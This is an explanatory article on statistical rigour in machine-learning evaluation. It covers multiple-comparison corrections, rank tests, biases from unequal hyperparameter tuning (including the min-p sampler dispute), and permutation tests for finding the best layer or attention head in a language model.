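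Correcting over all 36 pairs keeps the chance of making any false claim about them to at most 5%, so the guarantee covers whichever pair a reader picks out after seeing the table. A correction over only the eight gaps between neighbouring models would not cover a direct comparison of first place with fourth. Those eight pairs also could not have been listed in advance, because the scores determine which models are neighbours.

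Counting all 36 comparisons instead of only the eight between neighbouring models did not change the result here, because Holm's divisor shrinks with each comparison that passes. All 28 gaps between models that are not neighbours are large enough to pass, as are five of the neighbouring ones. Either way, three comparisons are left and the divisor for the next test is 3.

Chandrahas had only overall accuracies, so the tests treat the models as if each had answered a different set of questions. Models tend to miss the same questions, and some of the three small gaps might be statistically significant in a test that used the individual answers. The correction also covers only the MMLU comparisons, while the Llama 3 table includes several benchmarks, so its guarantee does not extend to a reader who searches the table for a benchmark on which a favourite model leads.

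Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, counted every pair for a different reason. They adapted Llama 3.1 8B to many languages with LoRA, which trains small add-on modules and leaves the original model unchanged. They compared seven adapted versions and the original on four benchmarks, once after training on 96 languages and once after 200. For each combination of benchmark and training set, they tested all 28 pairs of systems and applied Holm's procedure. They explain that the size of the family then doesn't depend on which systems score best. Testing only the winner against the other seven would have meant correcting for seven tests, even though any of the eight systems could have won.

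In an earlier stage of the same study, the researchers trained 22 configurations on ten languages, ranked them, and compared the top three with each other on the four benchmarks. They acknowledge that they chose this family of 12 tests after they knew the ranking. Two results were significant, both on a benchmark of translated text, with Holm-adjusted p-values of 0.002 and 0.011. Undoing the adjustment gives original p-values of about 0.00017 and 0.001. But 22 configurations make 231 pairs, any of which could have ended up in the top three. A Bonferroni correction for 231 tests gives about 0.04 and 0.23, so only the first result remains significant.

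Even the all-pairs design corrects for multiple comparisons separately within each combination of benchmark and training set. There are eight such families, so the chance of at least one false claim among them could be as high as 40%. The study's main finding, that every adapted version did worse than the original model on reading comprehension after both training runs, had adjusted p-values of 0.0002 or less and would remain significant if all 224 tests were treated as one family. A weaker result, such as one version's gain on translated text after training on 200 languages (p = 0.027), probably would not.

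### Separate corrections within one paper

Many papers correct for multiple comparisons separately within each figure panel or for each model. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision models with brain data, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to the 18 comparisons for each dataset and brain region. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% within one panel, but not for a claim about the panel with the clearest effect. If there are no real effects, each panel has about a 5% chance of containing a false positive, so a study with many panels will probably have at least one false positive.

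Small families have a practical advantage. The study computes its p-values from 1,000 random resamples of the data, so the smallest possible value is about 0.002. In a family of 26 or more tests, the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is below that, so a single real effect could not pass, however large it was. Testing a larger family requires more resamples.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies Holm's procedure separately to each of two models, correcting for eight attacks on each. The chance of making any false claim is therefore at most 5% within each model and at most 10% across both. The study also applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to its 30 headline results together, and all 30 pass.

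That Benjamini–Hochberg check could not have failed. The 30 results were on the list because they were already significant, and two marginal results that had missed significance were left off. The threshold for the largest p-value is always 0.05, so any list of results that are individually significant at 0.05 passes in full. The findings still look solid, because the largest p-value on the list is below 0.001, and 30 p-values that small would pass even in a family of 1,500 tests.

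*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies models trained on gene activity in single cells. It provides a more informative check by repeating the Benjamini–Hochberg correction with three families of tests: the 95 designated as confirmatory, all 153, and a set of 27 with one per analysis. Of 17 headline conclusions, 12 held in all three families. The other five depend on the choice of family, which would not have been visible if the paper had reported only one.

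### How easy comparisons weaken the correction

The false discovery rate is an average over all the significant results, which suits a claim about a broad pattern. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates a question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. It compared this design with one in which the last step also receives the original question, using three models on ten benchmarks. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 18 of the 30 comparisons were significant gains for the added context, two were significant losses and ten were inconclusive. If about one of the 20 significant results is false, the conclusion that the extra context usually helps is still sound. The correction would give much less protection to a paper whose main claim was just one of those 18 gains.

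Suppose a lab tests a new system against ten rivals on ten datasets, which makes 100 comparisons. Nine rivals are so outdated that the new system is certain to beat them significantly on every dataset. The tenth is the best existing method, and the new system is exactly as good, so the ten null hypotheses comparing these two are true.

The 90 easy wins fill the first 90 ranks of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The smallest p-value from the ten tests against the best rival therefore has rank 91, where the threshold is 91 × 0.05/100 = 0.0455, close to the uncorrected 0.05. If the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is at least 1 − (1 − 0.0455)^10, or 37%. If one is, the lab can announce that it has beaten the best existing method on that dataset.

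The procedure controls the false discovery rate as intended, since the rate in this example is only 0.5%. The table shows the effect of adding easy comparisons to the same ten tests against the best rival.

| Easy comparisons added | False discovery rate under Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance of a false win over the best rival, Benjamini–Hochberg | Same chance, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
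| 10 | 2.5% | 24% | 5% |
| 30 | 1.25% | 33% | 5% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 37% | 5% |

As the lab's reported error rate falls, its headline result becomes less reliable. Holm's procedure doesn't have this weakness, because after the easy wins it still divides 0.05 by the ten comparisons that remain. The lab could also keep Benjamini–Hochberg and treat the ten important tests as a separate family.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models offer help that goes beyond the user's request. It reports the correlations between nine measures across 16 models, which makes 36 tests. Many of the correlations are strong, and at least 25 pass Holm's procedure. A measure called Recovery correlates more weakly with six established benchmarks. Three of those six correlations are significant without correction, and the same three pass Benjamini–Hochberg, but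 none passes Holm. The three may well be real, but Benjamini–Hochberg was a weak test of them, because at least 28 of the 36 results pass it and its threshold for these correlations was therefore at least 0.039, hardly stricter than 0.05.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the procedures on data with planted effects, so the correct findings were known. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of the results it flagged were wrong.

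*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, recommends Benjamini–Hochberg as the default for researchers who run many tests and report which are significant. That is reasonable for a list of leads to follow up. For a headline result, the tutorial's advice to choose one primary metric before running the experiment is more useful. If the researcher also fixes the comparison in advance, the headline result is a family of one test and needs no correction.

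### Rank tests and the pool of methods

When researchers compare several methods over many datasets, they often use a recipe that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006. It starts with the Friedman test. On each of N datasets, the researcher ranks the k methods from 1 (best) to k, then averages each method's ranks. If the methods are equally good, every average should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far the averages R₁, …, R_k stray from that value:

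Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R_j − (k + 1)/2)².

Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Using ranks makes datasets with different scales comparable and keeps a dataset with very large differences from dominating the result.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applied the test to six small open models that answered the same 1,497 questions, treating each question as a dataset. Q was 22.2, which gives p = 0.0005, so the models are not all equally good. It then tested all 15 pairs to find out which models differ. Five pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

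That correction is still needed after a significant Friedman test. If one method is much worse than the rest, the Friedman test will almost certainly be significant, and comparisons among the other methods are then as likely to produce false positives as if the test had not been run. Fisher's least significant difference, which researchers in biology often use, has the same flaw because it leaves pairwise tests uncorrected once an overall test is significant. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, found about 3,700 papers that reported using this procedure.

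Demšar's recipe therefore continues with the Nemenyi test, which declares two methods different if their average ranks differ by at least

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

The constant q grows with the number of methods. At a family-wise error rate of 0.05, it is 1.96 for two methods, 2.34 for three and 2.73 for five. The Bonferroni–Dunn test, a variant that only compares each method with a single baseline, uses smaller constants.

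In the Nemenyi test, whether two methods differ significantly depends on which other methods are in the pool. Suppose method A beats method B on 15 of 20 datasets. Their average ranks are 1.25 and 1.75, and the difference of 0.5 exceeds the critical difference of 0.44, so A is significantly better. If the pool also includes a method C that is worse than both on every dataset, the ranks of A and B don't change, but the critical difference rises to 0.74, and A is no longer significantly better.

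The pool can also create a significant difference. If A beats B on 13 of 20 datasets, the difference in average rank is 0.3, which is not significant. If three more methods join the pool and land between A and B on those 13 datasets and below both on the other seven, A is four ranks ahead of B on 13 datasets and one rank behind on seven, an average lead of 2.25. The critical difference for five methods is 1.36, so A's lead is now significant.

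Corrected pairwise tests have a milder form of the problem. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) uses two groups of four classifiers to show that Holm's result for a pair can change with the other methods in the comparison, and objects that researchers can manipulate significance by including or excluding methods. In the MMLU ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03 by a normal approximation. It is not significant among nine models because Holm's procedure splits the 5% error rate among this pair and two other close pairs. Without Llama 3 8B and Nemotron-4 340B in the table, it would be the only close pair left and Holm's procedure would declare it significant, even though Claude's and GPT-4o's answers would be the same.

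Any correction that protects against picking the best-looking pair must depend on the pool of methods, because a larger pool offers more pairs to pick from. An uncorrected test of A against B gives the same result whatever the pool, but it offers no such protection. Under Holm, the other methods affect only the threshold, while under Nemenyi they also affect the measured difference between A and B. That is a good reason to prefer the approach of Srivastava and colleagues, who used a Friedman test followed by Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm's correction over all pairs. Each Wilcoxon test uses only the scores of the two methods being compared. A researcher could still manipulate the result by choosing which methods to include, but fixing the pool before seeing any results prevents this.

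### How often papers correct at all

Many papers with several significance tests make no correction for multiple comparisons. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, published between 2000 and 2018. Thirteen used significance tests, with between one and 2,000 tests per paper and a median of 100. Of the 12 that needed a correction, five made one, six did not, and one corrected some analyses but left 84 tests uncorrected. The researchers accepted any recognised method of correction. They had collected the papers for another review and warn that the sample may not represent other areas of machine learning.

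*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) gives a more recent count, covering 71 studies of SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class to help a classifier learn it. The share of studies without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Of the 52 studies that used tests, 27 corrected for multiple comparisons. Another 19 ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, although they compared their method with a median of six competitors. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%.

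The review adds that the studies ran their tests on the same data splits they had used to choose their settings. Even the 27 studies that applied a correction therefore counted only the competitors in their tables, not the settings they had tried.

The lowest figure, 8%, comes from Yom-Tov's *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False*, a blog post about the information retrieval conference SIGIR 2025. Yom-Tov checked a sample of 64 papers, 63 of which compared some measure several times. Of those 63, 25 used significance tests, and two of the 25 corrected for multiple testing.

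With only two papers out of 25, the true rate at the conference could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Yom-Tov does not explain how he drew the sample, and he checked it alone. He counted a paper as needing tests only if it had a table with many comparable numbers, so he may have missed subtler cases. He also looked at a related conference, CHIIR, where some papers reported whether results passed stricter thresholds such as 0.01 and 0.001. From those papers he estimated that about 45% of the significant results would survive a Bonferroni correction.

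These counts can't show a trend, because they come from different fields and follow different rules. They also measure only whether a paper made a correction, so a paper that corrected for the wrong family of comparisons still counts as a success.

### The case against adjusting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think researchers should not correct at all. Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that adjustments rest on an implausible assumption, the "universal null hypothesis" that none of the effects under study is real. He held that data about nature are not random numbers, and that scientists who correct penalize themselves for collecting more information by missing real effects. Thomas Perneger argued similarly in the *British Medical Journal* in 1998 that corrections make the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran, and that they reduce false positives only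 by missing more real effects. He recommended that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of language models, reports 18 significance tests at a threshold of 0.05 and does not correct them, on the grounds that each result comes with its effect size and standard error. Readers can apply a correction themselves because they know the number of tests. But the study also discloses that the researchers reran two tests on a larger dataset because the first results were borderline (p = 0.061 and p = 0.122). Collecting more data only when a result is inconclusive creates another opportunity for a false positive, which a count of 18 does not include.

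Rothman and Perneger thought that corrections were too strict, but Lazic argues that in practice they are too weak, because researchers can choose the family, the error rate and the procedure after seeing the results. His example is an experiment with two strains of mice and three doses of a drug. A standard analysis produces three p-values, for strain, dose and their interaction, and researchers rarely correct for the three. If the same experiment measures 20,000 genes, researchers correct over all the genes for one comparison of doses and ignore the other comparisons. He sees no principle behind this, only custom and the default settings of statistical software.

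Researchers also never count many of their analyses in any family of tests. They look at plots before deciding what to test, try several models and rerun the analysis as data come in. Different groups analyse the same public dataset without counting one another's tests. Lazic prefers to shrink the estimated effects towards zero or towards each other, which reduces exaggerated results directly. He also revives a measure that Steinfatt proposed in 1979, the number of false positives expected by chance divided by the number of significant results. For the 12 min-p tests, that is 0.6 expected false positives divided by 5 significant results, or 12%.

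Rothman and Perneger's argument works best when a paper reports every test and singles none out, because readers can then see the failures beside the successes and judge each result on its own evidence. It doesn't work for a paper that tries 20 configurations and reports only the best, because readers can't allow for the other 19. The universal null hypothesis is also sensible to test in that situation, since a sceptical reader would want to rule out the possibility that none of the 20 changes made any difference.

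Lazic's objection is harder to answer, because nobody can count every analysis that a researcher considered. An incomplete count is still much better than none. Suppose a researcher runs 60 independent tests with no real effects, reports 20 of them and applies a Bonferroni correction for 20. The chance that at least one of the 60 passes the threshold is about 14%, nearly three times the 5% limit that the correction is meant to enforce. Without any correction it would be 95%.

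## Comparing best scores found with unequal tuning

Corrections for multiple tests usually account for the comparisons in a table, but not for the configurations tried to produce each entry. A table that compares two methods usually shows one score for each, often the best of several configurations. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations researchers try before reporting its best score. Researchers often give their own method a larger budget than they give competing methods.

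Suppose a lab compares methods A and B, and every configuration of both has the same true score. The lab tries 60 configurations of A and six of B, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The expected maximum of 60 such errors is 2.32 points and that of six is 1.27, so A's best score will be 1.05 points higher than B's on average. A will have the higher best score 91% of the time, because each of the 66 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 60 of them belong to A.

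### Testing the two best scores

The lab now tests whether A's best score is significantly higher than B's. It has made only one comparison, so a Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by one and changes nothing. The test still assumes that the gap between equally good methods averages zero, but here it averages 1.05 points. The table shows the results for a one-sided test at 0.05, which requires a lead of 2.33 points.

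| Configurations tried (A / B) | Average lead of A's best score | Chance that A's best score is higher | Chance that the test declares A better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 1 | 2.32 points | 98% | 49% |
| 60 / 6 | 1.05 points | 91% | 5% |
| 60 / 60 | 0 | 50% | under 0.1% |

If the lab runs B only once, at its default setting, the test is wrong about half the time. Picking the best of many scores raises the reported score but also narrows its spread, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points instead of the 1.4 that the test assumes. With 60 configurations against six, the errors from these two effects happen to cancel, which is why the middle row shows 5%.

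Using more benchmarks does not remove the bias from unequal tuning. Suppose the lab repeats the comparison on 20 benchmarks and counts wins. A sign test at the 0.05 level requires 15 wins out of 20, and A gets at least that many 99% of the time. Extra benchmarks make the false conclusion more likely because they measure the bias more precisely.

The lab could instead correct for all 360 pairs of one A configuration and one B configuration. That would limit false positives, but it would require a lead of about 5 points, so the lab would miss most real differences. A's estimated lead would still be 1.05 points too high.

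This lead is all noise, so rerunning the two winners on fresh data removes it. In practice, configurations also differ in true quality. If the one-point spread came from these differences, A's best configuration would be better than B's by 1.05 points on average, and the lead would persist on fresh data. The lab would still be wrong to call A the better method, since trying 54 more configurations of B would on average close the gap.

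### The sampler sweep

The min-p dispute began with tuning. Schaeffer writes that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that he could make almost any sampler look best by not controlling for tuning. The min-p paper had reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as well as human ratings, and had claimed superior performance "across benchmarks and temperatures".

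Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They used each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which makes 18 models. They compared min-p, top-p, standard sampling and top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens. Each sampler ran at 31 temperatures, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds. Min-p, top-p and top-k also had six cut-off values each, which gives 186 configurations for each of them and 31 for standard sampling, or nearly 32,000 runs across all models and seeds. The sweep and a later rerun took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

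To give each sampler the same tuning budget, they averaged each configuration's score over the seeds, drew N configurations at random for each sampler and recorded the highest score. They repeated the draw 150 times for every N from 1 to 100 and averaged the results to get a curve of each sampler's expected best score against N. They also computed min-p's best score minus the best score of any other sampler at the same N.

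For 15 of the 18 models, the choice of sampler made little difference, and for the other three top-p did better. The original authors objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, a format the critics had copied from the authors' own notebook. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher for the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The prompt format can therefore also change which sampler scores best.

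Comparing min-p with the best of the other samplers puts it at a disadvantage, because its best score comes from N configurations and theirs comes from up to 3N. If all four samplers were identical and their scores differed only by noise, min-p would trail by about 0.55 standard deviations on average at N = 6. The separate curves don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the samplers perform alike.

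The sweep also tunes temperature separately for each sampler. At temperature 0 every sampler picks the most probable token, so all four are the same algorithm, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures. Comparing the best scores therefore mostly compares the samplers at settings where they barely differ. This is the right comparison for someone who wants the most accurate answers to mathematics problems, but it can't show whether min-p loses less accuracy at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the original paper's data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures.

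### Judged win rates

The min-p paper also used a language model to judge creative writing, and reported each sampler's win rate against standard sampling at temperature 1. Using data posted by the min-p paper's first author, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as standard sampling. If min-p, top-p and standard sampling had been tried in 20, 10 and 2 configurations, noise alone would put min-p's best score, on average, 0.33 standard deviations above top-p's and 1.3 above standard sampling's.

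Min-p and top-p each had two win rates. For min-p, the paper reported the higher one, 52.01% with a cut-off of 0.05, and left out 50.14% with a cut-off of 0.01. For top-p, it reported the lower one, 50.07% at p = 0.9, and left out 50.43% at p = 0.98. Reporting the better score for both would have reduced min-p's lead only from 1.94 to 1.58 points. The larger problem is that the paper gave no margins of error. A win rate of 52% is two standard errors above 50% only if the judge has compared at least about 2,500 pairs.

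### A sampler with nothing to tune

A year later, the same conference selected another sampler for an oral presentation. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) proposed keeping every token whose probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. When the most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the threshold is about 65% and only the first is kept. Users don't have to set a cut-off, and the paper reports that the rule consistently outperforms existing samplers at mathematics, reasoning and creative writing.

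Schaeffer objects that the headline results compare p-less with rival methods at single default settings. Tan and colleagues searched more widely for one of their three models, and the gap shrank. On GSM8K, the area under the curve of accuracy against temperature was 0.264 for top-p with p = 0.4 and 0.267 for p-less. Schaeffer adds that the differences largely vanish in his preliminary sweeps with equal budgets.

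This objection is weaker than the one against min-p. A sampler without a cut-off has only one configuration at each temperature, so comparing it with one default per rival gives every method the same number of attempts. The wider search gave top-p more attempts, and top-p only matched p-less on this benchmark. The evidence supports the claim that p-less can match a tuned top-p without tuning, which is useful but weaker than the paper's claim.

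### When the search space decides the winner

Trying the same number of configurations for each method can still give a misleading comparison if the search covers the wrong ones. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this with optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. They trained an image classifier with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. When they tuned only the learning rate, as an influential earlier study had done, SGD was more accurate. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam that researchers usually leave at its default, the two performed equally well. The error bars were narrow in both experiments, so each conclusion looked statistically sound.

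The best values of ε were between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam divides each step by ε plus a measure of the parameter's recent gradients. When ε is that large, the measure hardly matters and Adam becomes almost the same as SGD with momentum. Whether Adam does as well as SGD therefore depends on whether Adam's search space includes such large values of ε.

Cooper and colleagues argue that significance tests can't cover this choice, because nobody draws search spaces at random from a known distribution. They instead imagine a demon that wants to mislead the researcher. The demon can run searches with any allowed search space and random seed, and delete the records it dislikes, within an expected computing time t. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if, for every statement p,

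¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

Here Bp means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about within time t. The formula rules out any p for which the demon could get the researcher to conclude p but could instead have got them to conclude not-p.

A cautious researcher can satisfy this by concluding p only if the results favour p and the demon could not have produced results favouring the opposite. Nobody can check every search the demon might run, so Cooper and colleagues give a practical version for random search, which draws configurations independently from a chosen distribution. The researcher runs K × R configurations, splits them into R groups of K, and concludes p only if every group supports it. This is safe if

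R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K),

where γ limits how much the allowed search distributions may differ. No distribution may make any configuration more than e^γ times as likely as another distribution does.

The number of runs the researcher needs depends heavily on γ. With groups of ten and a demon limited to 10,000 runs, the researcher needs about 530 runs when γ = 0.1 and about 47,000 when γ = 1, which is more than the demon has. The theorem also can't cover the dispute over Adam, because a search that fixes ε and one that varies it differ by more than any finite γ allows.

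In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule that doesn't require unanimity, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. They ran each optimiser 200 times, took the majority verdict of 11 randomly drawn records, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. About 79% of the verdicts were that SGD did not beat Adam, so they would accept that conclusion if they required 75% agreement but conclude nothing if they required 80%.

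### Expected validation performance

An earlier remedy avoids choosing a budget at all. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve of the best score that a researcher should expect after n random configurations, for every n up to the number tried. They call it expected validation performance, because it uses scores on validation data, the held-out data on which researchers choose configurations. It needs no extra runs. If P is the share of runs that satisfy a condition, the estimate is

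Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

summed over the observed scores v. With three runs that scored 70, 72 and 78, the estimate for n = 2 is 70 × 1/9 + 72 × 3/9 + 78 × 5/9, or 75.1.

Dodge and colleagues used the curves to show that the better model can depend on the tuning budget. In classifying film reviews into five levels of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple linear model, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten configurations, and the neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything they recommend reporting about tuning.

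Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average. The formula is based on drawing runs with replacement, so the same run can be drawn twice. In the example with three runs, the average best score over pairs of different runs is 76, not 75.1. The bias is largest when n is close to the number of runs, so it lowers the estimate most for the less-tuned method. For the lab with 60 runs of A and six of B, the formula gives averages of 1.24 for A and 1.01 for B at a budget of six. This reduces A's false lead from 1.05 points to 0.23, and Tang and colleagues' estimator, which uses only different runs, removes the rest. But their estimator has a higher variance, and estimators with a small bias can lead to fewer wrong conclusions about which model is better.

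The usual margins of error for these curves are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 runs and calculated 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs. By n = 20, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The best scores affect these curves most, and resampling can't produce a score higher than the best one observed.

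Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, construct confidence bands for the best score at every tuning budget. They first calculate a band that contains the whole distribution of single-run scores with a chosen probability. The chance that the best of k runs is at most y is the chance for one run raised to the power k, so the same band also gives one for the best score at each budget. Their reanalysis of earlier data shows why such bands are needed. Two samples of 25 runs per model gave contradictory answers about whether one neural network ever beats another, and the curves of best score against budget gave no sign that the answers were unreliable.

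Dodge and colleagues made no claims about budgets larger than the number of runs. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie and He, 2025) derives a law that predicts how random search will keep improving near the best configuration. The law's parameters include the best achievable loss, so a researcher can estimate how much more tuning would reduce the loss. In tests on language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification, the law began to apply after one or two runs.

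### What equal budgets leave open

Researchers still have to decide what counts as an equal budget. Ten runs of a large model can take longer than 100 runs of a small one, so Dodge and colleagues also plotted scores against training time. On another sentiment task, simple word vectors did best with less than two hours of training. With between about six hours and a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pretrained language model, with its weights frozen. With ten days, training ELMo's weights as well was better. An equal number of runs also favours methods with few settings, since six configurations explore one setting much better than they explore five.

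Some tuning happens before the counted trials begin. A default value may come from hundreds of earlier experiments or from a guess, and developers know from experience which values suit their own method. A tuning curve with a valid confidence band doesn't account for this earlier tuning, because Lourie and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the search distribution that the researcher chose.

The sampler sweep has this weakness too. Schaeffer and colleagues took their cut-off values from the min-p paper, with small changes, and tested top-p only from 0.7 to 0.99. That range excludes p = 0.4, the value at which top-p matched p-less. Because p = 0.4 did well on a measure that includes high temperatures, it may not have raised top-p's best score in the sweep, but there is no way to tell from the sweep. Cooper and colleagues recommend widening each range until performance starts to fall, and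 stating how the range was chosen.

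## Searching a neural network for the best layer or position

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also search many configurations, in their case locations in the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. To find where a model represents something, such as whether a statement is true, a researcher looks for the signal at every layer and reports the layer where it is clearest. To steer a model's behaviour, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer, tries different layers and strengths, and reports the combination that worked best. One run of the model yields the activations at every location, so scoring a thousand locations takes little more compute than scoring one. The best of those thousand scores is then subject to the winner's curse.

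### A search over 1,089 locations

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined whether demographic groups whose opinions differ more are also further apart in the activations of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. The study covers 169 groups from Pew Research Center surveys. Each group combines two attributes, such as an age range and a political party, and there are six types of combination. For each type, Robbani measured the distances between the groups' survey answers and the distances between the model's activations when the prompt describes a member of each group. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

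Robbani computed this score at 1,089 locations: 1,024 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), 32 feed-forward blocks, and 33 points along the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). An attention head had the highest score for all six types.

The study guards against selection bias in three ways. It uses a permutation test, which compares the best score with the best scores from shuffled data. It also chooses the head using three of the four prompt templates and scores it on the fourth. Finally, it chooses the head on a random half of the groups and scores it on the other half, repeats this 200 times, and takes the median.

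| Type of group | Best score in the search | Scored on a fourth prompt | Scored on the other half of the groups | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | below 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | below 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
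| Race and religion | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.0155 |

(For the three types that include race, the best scores come from the slightly smaller set of groups used for the corrections. On the full set they are 0.61, 0.50 and 0.45.)

Either holding out a fourth prompt or splitting the groups lowers the scores by about 0.15 on average, and the score for race and religion falls by more than half when the groups are split. A head that happens to match these groups' opinions will probably match them again on the fourth prompt, because that prompt describes the same groups. Splitting the groups removes this advantage but leaves only half the data for choosing the head, so the search may choose a worse one.

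Robbani also concludes that heads capture the groups' opinions better than the residual stream does. The raw comparison favors heads, because it sets the best of 1,024 heads against the best of only 33 points in the stream. Robbani therefore added 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head, and selected the best location of each kind in the same way, scoring on a held-out prompt. The heads still scored highest for every type of group, although the margin for education and income was small (0.54, against 0.51 for the stream and 0.49 for the projections).

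### The maximum-statistic permutation test

The permutation test is the randomisation test that Jensen and Cohen discussed, applied to locations in a network. It has five steps:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels, which here are the names of the groups in the survey data.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and record the best score, wherever it occurs.
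4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Robbani did so 2,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose best score was at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

If no location carries the signal, the real labelling is equivalent to another random labelling. Its best score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001 best scores, so it falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

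In Robbani's shuffled data, the best head's score averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the type. The threshold that only 5% of shuffles exceeded was between 0.34 and 0.46, so a correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence when it is the best of 1,024. The real best scores exceeded the thresholds for all six types, and all six p-values remain significant after Holm's correction across the types.

The shuffles covered only the heads. Including the other 65 locations could only have raised the thresholds, though probably not by much. The weakest result, for race and religion, was not significant when Robbani repeated the study on three versions of another model, Qwen3-8B. Its p-values were 0.15, 0.062 and 0.096, while the other five types were significant every time.

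A significant result shows that some location carries the signal, but that location may not be the one that scored best. Across 200 random splits, the same head scored best 87 times for religion and party, while no head scored best more than 22 times for race and religion.

The shuffled searches must also include the researcher's other choices. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied four attention heads in the language model Gemma 4 31B that the researchers had picked by switching heads off. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of copying, which gives p = 0.0013. Taking the best result across three measures and three cut-offs in each shuffle raised the p-value to 0.0133.

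When a search is repeated thousands of times on shuffled labels, often only its last step has to be rerun. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs in a model's activations that the model was trained on benchmark questions, fits its classifiers by ridge regression. The predictions of a ridge regression are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes this matrix once for each layer, and each shuffle needs only one multiplication per layer. For 24 layers, 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop.

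### Correlated layers and the power that Bonferroni loses

Each layer adds a fairly small update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers usually have similar scores. A Bonferroni correction still counts every layer as a separate test. The permutation test shuffles the labels but keeps the activations fixed, so similar layers also get similar scores in each shuffle. If all 32 layers are similar, the best score in a shuffle is only a little higher than a single layer's score, so the significance threshold is lower than Bonferroni's.

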